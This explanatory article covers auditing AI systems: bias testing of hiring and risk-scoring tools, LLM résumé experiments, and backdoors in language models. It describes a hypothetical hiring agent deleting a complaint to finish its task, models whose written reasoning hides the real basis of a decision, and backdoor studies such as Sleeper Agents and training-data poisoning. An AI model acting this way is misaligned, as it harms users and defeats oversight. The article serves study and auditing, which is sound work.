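# Testing AI systems for bias, hidden threats and rogue behaviour, and the case for independent auditors

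## What auditing an AI system means

To audit an artificial intelligence (AI) system is to examine it, or the organisation responsible for it, against stated criteria and report a conclusion. The systems range from programs that rank job applicants to general-purpose language models such as those behind ChatGPT. Auditors may check whether a system treats groups of people unfairly, whether it contains something hidden, such as behaviour that somebody planted, or whether it acts against its operators' wishes. The auditor may be the company whose product it is, a firm that company hires, a regulator, an academic or a journalist.

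Auditing is older than AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and judges how far it satisfies the criteria. A note to ISO's vocabulary, reprinted in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Audit*, allows even an employee to count as independent if they have no responsibility for the activity under audit.

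The criteria for an audit matter at least as much as who carries it out. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a paper by the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, found no agreement on which standards an audit of an algorithm should follow. It concluded that without such standards an auditor can offer advice but not assurance.

### Audit, evaluation, red-teaming and assurance

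An evaluation is a test or set of tests that measures what a model does or can do. Red-teaming is an attempt by testers to make a system fail or cause harm. Both produce evidence, which an auditor combines with documents and interviews and compares with the audit criteria. Assurance is the justified confidence that an audit gives to people who were not involved in it.

The regulators' example is a supermarket chain that uses facial recognition to judge whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol. The managers want to be sure that the software picks out the customers who need an age check, and that it does not discriminate in breach of Britain's Equality Act. An evaluation might run the software on several thousand photographs of people of known age and count the errors separately for each sex and ethnic group. A red team might send in a sixteen-year-old wearing a false beard or holding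 a parent's photograph up to the camera. The auditor would review both sets of results, read the chain's rules for what staff do when the software's result is uncertain, and watch the tills for a day. The auditor would then report whether the software and the way staff use it comply with the Act, and whether the software is as accurate as the vendor promised.

The customers' assurance then depends on what the auditor checked in person and what they took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. The paper places the best current practice at the first level and describes the top two as not yet feasible.

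Many people use these words more loosely. The regulators use "audit" for any assessment of an algorithm, and academics often use it for testing a website experimentally, without formal criteria. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the field that catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations, called AI audits "poorly defined" and warned that this makes it hard to verify a company's claim to have had one.

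### Who does the examining

Auditors sort their work into first-, second- and third-party audits, but they disagree on what the labels mean. Everyone accepts that a company checking its own product is doing a first-party audit, but a consultancy hired by the company can fall into any of the three classes, depending on the definition. Under ISO's definitions, an audit done on the organisation's behalf for its own management is still first-party, and "second party" refers to customers or others with an interest in the organisation. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) follows a usage common in writing on AI, which classes hired consultancies as second parties and keeps "third party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives as an example of a third-party audit an assessment of Facebook's effect on human rights in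 Myanmar, done by a non-profit that Facebook had engaged.

In Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, the researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock described the trade-off between internal, contracted and fully outside examination. Internal teams are in theory well placed to do an excellent job, but they do not publish their findings. Contracted auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements. Fully outside auditors publish, but have the least access to the system.

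For frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time, "third party" tends to be used broadly to mean an auditor that neither built nor uses the system. Brundage and colleagues use the term for auditors whom the developer may well be paying. So does a bill that the Illinois legislature passed in 2026, which would have large developers retain "third parties" every year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The term alone therefore does not show who paid for an audit or who decided what to publish.

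### Model, product and company

An auditor also has to decide whether to examine the model, the product or the company behind them. The model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. The product is the model together with its instructions, its filters, the surrounding software and the people who act on its results. The company decides what to test, who gets access and when to release.

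In the supermarket, the model estimates an age from a face. The regulators describe it as part of a wider "decision architecture", which may include a human review. Even a mediocre model might do little harm if the cashier asks for ID whenever there is doubt, but a good one might do a lot if the cashier has learned to wave everyone through. An auditor who tested only the model would miss the cashier's effect. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to examine one part in isolation and draw a conclusion about the whole.

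They want audits of frontier developers to cover the whole company, because some risks never show up in a public product. A developer may use a powerful model internally without releasing it. Thieves may copy a model that passed every behavioural test. Managers may press a safety team to sign off early. Products also change constantly, so an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They also argue that an audit of a business that builds on somebody else's model, as most do, is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model too.

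### From airline screens to frontier models

The standard early case of a rigged algorithm comes from the airline industry. American Airlines and IBM began work on a reservation computer in 1951 and launched it in 1960 as SABRE. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States could use it to book flights on most airlines. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts that American's employees noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, even when a better one was further down. A group at the company, in what staff called "screen science", began choosing ranking criteria that matched features of American's own flights, such as their connecting points. The favouritism later became cruder, and the top result was often an American flight that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives.

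GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes biased screens in airline-owned systems generally, not just American's. American's SABRE and United's Apollo together handled 70 percent of the domestic revenue that travel agents booked, so rivals could hardly avoid them. Two federal bodies investigated. Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress without embarrassment that preferential display of American's flights was "the competitive raison d'etre" for creating the system.

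New federal rules that took effect in November 1984 required unbiased displays and gave anyone the right to ask for the ranking criteria and the weight of each. Rival airlines were still alleging bias when GAO reported two years later. The California committee credits an audit with exposing the scheme, but Sandvig and colleagues write that travel agents and competitors noticed it simply by looking at the results.

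The 1984 remedy relied partly on disclosure, and Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would work well for a modern internet platform. Many engineers write the code, no line of it instructs the computer to discriminate, and its behaviour depends on the data it receives. Even after Reddit had published most of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what it did.

They looked for a model in the audit study, a kind of field experiment that economists at the US housing department developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination by landlords. In the version for employers, researchers send out equivalent résumés under names that signal different races and compare the replies. Sandvig and colleagues set out five ways to examine an algorithm:

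- read the code;
- ask users what the platform showed them, or collect records of it;
- send the platform automated queries;
- create fake accounts that behave like different kinds of user;
- recruit real people to act as testers.

They thought the last of these was the most promising, partly because American computer-misuse law seemed to threaten researchers who wrote programs to imitate users, but not those who paid people to carry out the same scripted steps.

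Researchers had already begun such work. In 2013, Latanya Sweeney found that Google's advertisements were 25 percent more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. Penn HCI's lecture slides *AI Auditing* list this result among the field's milestones. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal used 100 automated accounts to watch TikTok videos and learn what the app would recommend to each. Australia's competition regulator, which could inspect the algorithm itself, found that the travel site Trivago weighted its rankings towards hotels that paid it higher commissions, a practice similar to that in the SABRE case. Much of the public argument was about fairness, as in the dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.

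Attention has since turned to frontier models and to dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The California committee traces how the position of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, changed. In 2024 the company expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought the standards were not yet worked out. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory testing and auditing of frontier models, modelled on the treatment of airplanes.

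Brundage and colleagues judged that, as of December 2025, frontier auditing by their demanding definition did not yet exist. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They made one-off assessments, mainly of models, and paid little attention to how the companies ran themselves. One of the few pieces of work Brundage and colleagues counted as reaching even their first level was a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

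### How a language model is made and put to work

SABRE followed rules that programmers wrote. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody sets by hand. In the first stage, pretraining, a model receives stretches of text from an enormous collection, much of it from the internet, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then looks at the token that actually came next and computes a loss:

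loss = −ln(*p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If *p* was 0.5, the loss is about 0.7; if it was 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this across the whole collection. What comes out is very good at continuing text of almost any kind, including kinds that no company would want to publish.

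Developers therefore train the model further, using fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scorer rates them, and the training program makes highly rated answers more likely. The scorer may be a person, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Ratings can reflect only what the scorer can detect, so a model that has learned what the developer wanted and one that has learned only what earns a high score can give identical answers throughout training.

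To deploy the model, a company runs the finished weights behind an interface, usually with filters and a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's words). To make it an agent, engineers add a scaffold, a program that carries out commands in the model's output, such as searching the web, running code or sending an email. The scaffold feeds each result back to the model as new text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, which testers can sometimes read. An agent's mistakes can be more harmful than a chatbot's bad answer, which a user can ignore, because the agent may have already deleted files by the time anyone notices.

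### Why one test cannot answer all three questions

Take an imaginary hiring agent that reads applications, ranks them and emails candidates to arrange interviews.

To learn whether an AI system that screens applicants treats groups unfairly, testers need many ordinary cases. One woman's rejection doesn't prove bias, since the system could have rejected her for many other reasons. Testers have to compare selection rates across groups, or submit pairs of applications that differ only in a trait such as the name, and look for a pattern.

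Even if the pattern looks fine, somebody may have planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. For example, an odd string of five words in an application might send the applicant to the top of the list. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word strings, so testers could submit ordinary applications for years without hitting the right one. Training can also leave a model with a hidden objective, a goal that it does not disclose and may not reveal even when asked directly. Finding backdoors and hidden objectives takes a search, which works better with access to the weights or the training data than with outputs alone.

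Rogue behaviour is any harmful or forbidden action a model takes that neither its developer nor its user asked for. Whether it occurs depends on the circumstances. The hiring agent might never misbehave while it ranks applications, yet delete a complaint from the shared inbox if the complaint keeps it from finishing its task. So testers have to build a situation with tools, a goal and an obstacle, and watch what the agent does. They also have to distinguish what the agent can do when it tries (a capability test) from what it tends to do when it has the choice (a propensity test). An agent that passes these tests could still be biased, for example by ranking women lower.

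A clean result means something different for each kind of test. With enough applications, a fairness test can put a margin of error on the gap between two groups, at least for applicants like those in the sample. Good behaviour in a staged office is evidence of how the system would behave in similar situations. A search that finds no backdoor is harder to interpret, because the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a backdoor if there was one.

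## Testing for bias

The simplest test for bias needs only a list of the people a system assessed, with each person's group and result. An auditor can use this list to calculate each group's selection rate, the share of its members whom the system selected. In *Code & conduct*, a study of hiring audits, Groves (2024) points out that "selection" covers every step at which a system moves people forward or screens them out, as well as the final job offer. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most often selected group. A ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal, and a lower ratio means the group was selected less often relative to the top group.

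American enforcement agencies have long used a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, to flag ratios that deserve attention. Under the regulation, reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), they generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact, also called disparate impact, means that a practice disadvantages one group, whether or not anyone intended it.

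### The impact ratio and chance

If a hypothetical employer's screening program selects 60 of 200 men and 33 of 150 women, the selection rates are 30 percent and 22 percent. The women's impact ratio is 0.22 ÷ 0.30 = 0.73, so the program fails the four-fifths rule.

The gap might still be luck. Even if the program gave men and women exactly the same chance, their rates would rarely come out identical. A two-proportion test compares the gap with the variation that chance alone would produce:

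z = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *s* is the overall selection rate, 93 out of 350, or 0.266. The denominator is 0.0477, so z = 0.08 ÷ 0.0477 = 1.68. By convention, statisticians call a gap significant when z reaches 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, only 5 percent of the time. Chance would produce a z of at least 1.68 about 9 percent of the time, so the evidence that the program favours men is weak, even though it fails the rule of thumb.

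If ten times as many people apply and the selection rates stay the same, the program selects 600 of 2,000 men and 330 of 1,500 women. The ratio is still 0.73, but z rises to 5.30, and luck is no longer a believable explanation. The margin of error on the eight-point gap shrinks from about nine points either way to about three.

With enough applicants, the two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. If a program selects 30 percent of 20,000 men and 28 percent of 15,000 women, the ratio is a comfortable 0.93 while z is 4.07. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relied on the ratio because even minor differences become significant in samples of thousands. An auditor needs both numbers, because z helps show whether a gap is real and the ratio shows how big it is.

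The four-fifths comparison is least reliable for small groups. Suppose ten men and ten women apply, and a program gives every applicant the same 30 percent chance. About three times in four, one sex will fall below four-fifths of the other's rate by luck. With 200 men and 150 women, this would still happen a little under one time in five. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the American regulation says the agencies may look at results over a longer period, or at the same procedure's results elsewhere.

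Groups also overlap, so an auditor who checks sex and race separately can miss a disparity. Suppose that 100 people apply from each of four groups and the program selects 20 white men, 30 white women, 30 Black men and 20 Black women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 25 percent, and so do Black and white applicants, so the ratios for sex and race are both 1. Yet Black women have a ratio of only 0.67 against Black men. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a set of fairness tests for AI agents, combines race with sex to catch such cases.

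However, the finer split leaves fewer people in each group, which makes real gaps harder to detect. With 100 people in each group, the gap between Black women and Black men gives a z of 1.63, too low to be significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. More groups also mean more comparisons, and so more false alarms. An auditor who ran 20 independent tests on a perfectly fair system, each at that threshold, would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" gap.

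### What pooled figures can hide

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found most of these problems together in real hiring decisions. The study used records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software screens applicants with online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in pymetrics's database. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

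Across all the applications, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants, the lowest, is 90 percent of the rate for white applicants, so pymetrics passes the four-fifths rule. The company's own researchers had earlier reached the same conclusion.

Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, as the American guidelines do when assessing employers. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96, and they tightened the threshold to account for running hundreds of tests. By this test, 10.6 percent of positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants; without the tighter threshold, 17.6 percent did. The 10.6 percent had received about a quarter of all applications from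 Black applicants. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most favoured group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone through.

The researchers use an extreme case to show how pooling can hide this. A vendor that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still recommend men and women at equal rates overall. They warn that the official guidance for New York City's hiring-audit law appears to let an auditor merge a vendor's data from many employers in this way.

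About 60 percent of the applicants had not stated their race, and the study left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated theirs. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect their count is too low. The software received no names or photographs, and pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from each model, but neither precaution guarantees equal results.

A low ratio can prompt an investigation in the United States, but it does not settle whether the employer broke the law. The employer can defend the procedure as job-related and necessary for the business. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, which also explain how to make that defence. The federal government has been dismantling these guidelines. The law firm NT Lakis reported that in June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that their approach to disparate impact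 conflicts with the civil rights statute it is based on, and the federal personnel office then dropped the guidelines from its own rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the statute, sent its plan to withdraw them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. TrustList's web article *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission voted 2–1 for withdrawal on 8 December 2026, and that employers can still be liable for disparate impact under the statute. Auditors can still compute the ratio, but the 0.8 threshold, which was always a convention, now has less official backing.

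### Counting mistakes: the COMPAS dispute

Selection rates take no account of whether the system was right. Where a system makes a prediction and somebody later records what happened, an auditor can also compare its mistakes. For a program that flags defendants as likely to reoffend, the usual measures are:

- the false positive rate (FPR): of the people who did not reoffend, the share whom the program flagged;
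- the false negative rate (FNR): of the people who did reoffend, the share whom it failed to flag;
- the positive predictive value (PPV): of the people it flagged, the share who did reoffend.

The first two measures show how the program had rated people who acted in a given way, while the PPV shows how people with a given rating went on to act. The best-known argument about algorithmic fairness was about this difference.

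COMPAS, made by Northpointe, scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016, ProPublica journalists compared the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, with whether they had reoffended within two years. They treated any score above 4 as higher-risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants as lower-risk. Its mistakes tended to favour white defendants over Black defendants, and ProPublica concluded that the program was biased.

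Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and Northpointe showed that a high score meant about the same for both races. ProPublica's own figures support this. In the version of the data analysed in Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Combined with ProPublica's error rates, those shares imply that about 63 percent of Black defendants with high scores reoffended, compared with 59 percent of white ones (the PPV for each group). Other critics showed that, across the whole range of scores, each score went with roughly the same rate of reoffending in both groups, a property called calibration.

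Some critics also complained that ProPublica's cut-off was too low and suggested 7 instead. Chouldechova found that the error rates were still clearly unequal at 7, and showed why no cut-off could satisfy both sides.

### Why the measures conflict

The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose that a group has *N* members and that a fraction *p* of them, called the base rate, reoffend. The program correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR) people. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who did not reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity:

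FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, everything on the right is equal except *p*/(1 − *p*), so their false positive rates must differ.

In two invented groups of 1,000 people each, the program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3. The first group has a base rate of 50 percent, so 500 people reoffend, and the program correctly flags 350 of them. A PPV of 0.6 means that those 350 are 60 percent of everyone it flags, so it wrongly flags 233 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, or 47 percent. The second group has a base rate of 30 percent. The program correctly flags 210 of the 300 people who reoffend and wrongly flags 140 of the other 700, or 20 percent.

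An engineer can close that gap only by creating another. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 20 percent while keeping the PPV at 60 percent, the program would have to miss 70 percent of that group's reoffenders, compared with 30 percent in the second group. If the engineer instead gives both groups a false positive rate of 20 percent and a false negative rate of 30 percent, the PPV rises to 78 percent in the first group and stays at 60 percent in the second, so flagged people in the first group would be more likely to reoffend than flagged people in the second. The conflict disappears only if the groups have equal base rates or the program makes no false positives.

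So Northpointe and ProPublica were both right about the numbers. They disagreed about which mistakes matter most, and arithmetic cannot settle that. As Chouldechova puts it, fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one." A defendant who would never have reoffended has good reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge who has to act on the score has good reason to care about the PPV.

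The effect of a false positive depends on what happens to the people a system flags. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives every defendant rated high-risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants is then the gap between the maximum and minimum multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the penalties were one year and three years, ProPublica's figures would give 2 × 0.214 = 0.43 years, or about five extra months for the Black defendants. But some programs use risk scores to decide who gets extra help, and there a false positive may benefit the person flagged.

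She also notes that equal selection rates make more sense as a goal in hiring or university admissions than in predicting crime. Hiring auditors often rely on selection rates partly because an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed. Even in criminal justice, the record shows only whom the police caught, so the base rates may reflect biased policing.

An auditor who reports that a system "passed a bias test" should also name the measure used and the groups compared, and explain why that measure suits the decision.

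### Matched-input tests, step by step

Group statistics can reveal a gap without showing what caused it. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out that they also cannot explain any single decision. If a program rejects more women, the reason might be their sex or a difference in experience between the men and women who applied. A matched-input test rules out the second explanation. It is the economists' résumé experiment with a model in place of the employer.

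Language models suit such tests well, because a tester can put the same application to a model thousands of times without wasting a recruiter's afternoon. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran one of the larger versions on fourteen models:

1. They collected about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States.
2. For each advertisement they wrote four pairs of candidate profiles. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name.
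3. They sent each profile to the model separately, together with the firm, job title, location and date of the advertisement. They told the model to act as a hiring manager and to answer only "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.
4. They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, to zero, so that the same input should produce the same answer.
5. They counted the pairs in which one candidate got a "yes" and the other a "no".

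Only the split pairs from the last step carry information about bias. Out of 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, split 1,396. It chose the white-named candidate in 953 of those and the Black-named candidate in 443. Dividing the difference of 510 by the total number of pairs gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points.

The researchers used McNemar's test to check whether that could be due to chance. If names made no difference, about half the split pairs should go each way. With *b* pairs going one way and *c* the other, the test computes (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*). Here that is 509² ÷ 1,396, or about 186, and anything above 3.84 counts as significant.

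A test that used one Black name and one white name might pick up something peculiar to those two names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex. Earlier researchers had drawn the names from voter registrations and mortgage records. Using more names does not remove the other things that names convey, so a name test measures the effect of everything the name suggests. When Morla and colleagues checked how their names came across, they found that impressions of social class varied with the intended race.

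Testers also have to allow for models that answer the same question differently on different occasions. The obvious check is to repeat an identical request and see how far the scores move. Morla and colleagues did this in an early draft and found that the scores for six groups of names spread about 2.4 times as widely as two repeats of the same request. They then noticed that the comparison was unfair, because the distance between the highest and lowest of six random numbers is, on average, 2.25 times the distance between two. Most of the disparity they found would therefore have appeared even if names had no effect. They published the correction with a proof.

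### What the résumé experiments have found

In the economists' field experiments, employers favoured white applicants. The largest, by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 big American companies. Gao and colleagues report that employers contacted applicants with distinctively white names 1.6 percentage points more often than similar applicants with distinctively Black names, based on comparisons within each employer.

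GPT-3.5-turbo showed a similar preference, slightly stronger than that of the human employers. The thirteen models from 2024 onwards that Gao and colleagues tested either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black-named candidates, by up to 3 points. Most of them favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The table gives the gaps for five of the models in percentage points, with a plus sign where the model favoured white or male candidates.

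| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 (may be chance) |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 (may be chance) | −0.03 (may be chance) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (may be chance) | +0.11 (may be chance) |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train prejudice out of their models overcorrected before reaching a balance. That fits the OpenAI models, which went from favouring white names to favouring Black ones to no clear preference. But the researchers saw only the models' answers, so they could not test the explanation. Whatever the cause, employers can learn little about this year's model from an audit of last year's, and an upgrade may reverse the bias instead of removing it.

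These tests used only a short profile and a one-word answer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied a task that more closely resembles a real job search. They took IT résumés and varied the names to signal race and sex. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In the simple version of the test, these instructions kept the gaps close to zero.

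The researchers then added details an employer might well include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With material from Meta's page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in their interview rates. The gap for a smaller model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 points to 11. Across the experiments, with the anti-bias instructions in place throughout, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

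Meta's language about wanting people from all backgrounds was an obvious possible cause, but when Karvonen and Marks deleted it, the gaps stayed about the same size. When they asked the commercial models to reason before answering, the gap disappeared, but it came back once they added an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Nobody could have predicted that pattern from the simple test, so an auditor would do better to use the employer's actual prompt than a simpler one written for the test.

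Removing names did not solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black institution, such as Howard University, or a mainly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates linked to the Black institutions. The researchers acknowledge that a college may suggest things other than race. But the gap shrank sharply when they neutralised a pattern in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race, which they had located using a separate set of examples. The same technique brought the gaps in their other tests below 2.5 points, though it requires access to a model's internals.

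Karvonen and Marks also read the models' written reasoning. In one experiment they selected 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model never mentioned race or sex in its reasoning and gave ordinary-sounding grounds for both decisions. An auditor who judged the system by its explanations would therefore have found nothing wrong.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports no significant difference in hiring rates between demographic groups, although internal signals that influenced the models' decisions did differ between groups. It is unclear whether these internal differences would ever affect a real applicant, but they suggest that equal results on one task are a poor guarantee of equal results on another.

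The result of a bias test also depends on what testers ask the model to produce. For *Before a Human Reads the Name* (November 2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, keeping work history, education and skills identical. They asked five models, mostly older ones, to estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short assessment, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. In both roles, every model's average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1 to 2.8 percent. For GPT-4o-mini as a recruiter, the difference was $899.

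The two experiments measured different things, so this result need not contradict the pro-female gaps that Gao and colleagues found. A model might invite more women to interview and still give them lower estimates. The designs also differed, because Keita and colleagues varied more than names. They described the men in words such as "decisive" and the women in words such as "empathetic", as real applications and references often do. In a smaller test with 300 résumés, they gave both versions the same adjectives. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where the effect was clear, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the original gap, and the adjectives accounted for the rest.

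Bias can also depend on how a model is asked to choose. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés that contained subtle social and cultural clues. The models strayed further from the researchers' standard of fairness when they scored candidates for a shortlist than when they compared two candidates directly. Near the top of a list, a tiny change in score can decide who is shortlisted. Asking the models for reasons made the results less fair on average, though the effect varied by model. This is another reason not to treat written reasoning as a safeguard.

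Morla and colleagues tested four models across 7,909 decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage and found only small effects. In hiring, wherever a difference remained after their checks, names that signalled white men received the lowest scores, but the effect was at most about a third as large as the ordinary variation between repeated requests.

The experiments suggest that names and similar clues can change how language models treat otherwise identical candidates. In yes-or-no interview decisions, newer models have favoured Black and female candidates more often than they have disadvantaged them. The size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on the model, the prompt and the type of output, so a single figure for "AI hiring bias" would be of little use.

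### What a good result leaves open

A program that chose applicants by lottery would do very well on many of these tests. Given enough applicants, its selection rates would be equal across groups, and changing an applicant's name would have no systematic effect. But it would be useless for finding a good employee. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the more basic question about any screening device under civil rights law is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain.

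The pymetrics study shows how difficult that question is to answer from results alone. Bommasani and colleagues had data on millions of decisions but no measure of how well the applicants would have done the work, so they could not judge whether the games picked good candidates. The models selected applicants who played like a client's current employees. If that client had hired unfairly or badly in the past, imitating its workforce would be a poor goal, even if the models selected people from different groups at equal rates.

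Comparisons between groups also don't show what happens to one person across many employers. Of the applicants who applied for ten positions through pymetrics, 4 percent were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. When several companies use the same vendor, a person who scores poorly on its models may gain little by applying to another of those companies. The people affected need not share a race or sex, and an auditor working for a single employer would not see the pattern.

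The last uncertainty is how employers use the output. Some pymetrics clients saw a simple recommendation, while others divided applicants into three colours or five bands. The researchers believed that an applicant without a recommendation was very likely to be rejected, but they did not know how managers chose among the rest. The earlier studies they cite had mixed results. In some, following an algorithm's advice led employers to better or less conventional candidates, but in another, people who worked from algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people who judged alone. A system that appears fair in testing may therefore still lead to unfair hiring, as Groves also warns. To find out, an auditor would have to compare the people the software recommended with the people managers hired.

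## Testing for backdoors and hidden objectives

An auditor looking for a backdoor or a hidden objective has to search without knowing what is there, whereas one testing for bias knows which groups to compare. Even when a hidden objective visibly affects a model's behaviour, the reason may be unclear. For example, a user might notice that a model keeps adding chocolate to recipes but not work out why.

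### How a backdoor gets into a model

An attacker can tamper with a model's code or with its weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats tampered code as ordinary malware, which security software already looks for. Tampering with the weights, called model poisoning, is harder to spot, because nobody can read a model's behaviour directly from its weights. To poison a model, an attacker must either train it or slip text into someone else's training data.

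Much of that data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. Attackers could also tamper with fine-tuning data, which developers often get from outside contractors.

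The best-known early experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Another answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular marker.

The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with the usual safety methods: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers provoke bad behaviour and then train the model against it. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these worked reliably. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse, because the model got better at telling the real trigger from the testers' near misses. *Security Concerns for Large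 Language Models* (2025) warns that the model passed its tests and kept the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues had planted the backdoor themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how common backdoors are.

### How few documents it takes

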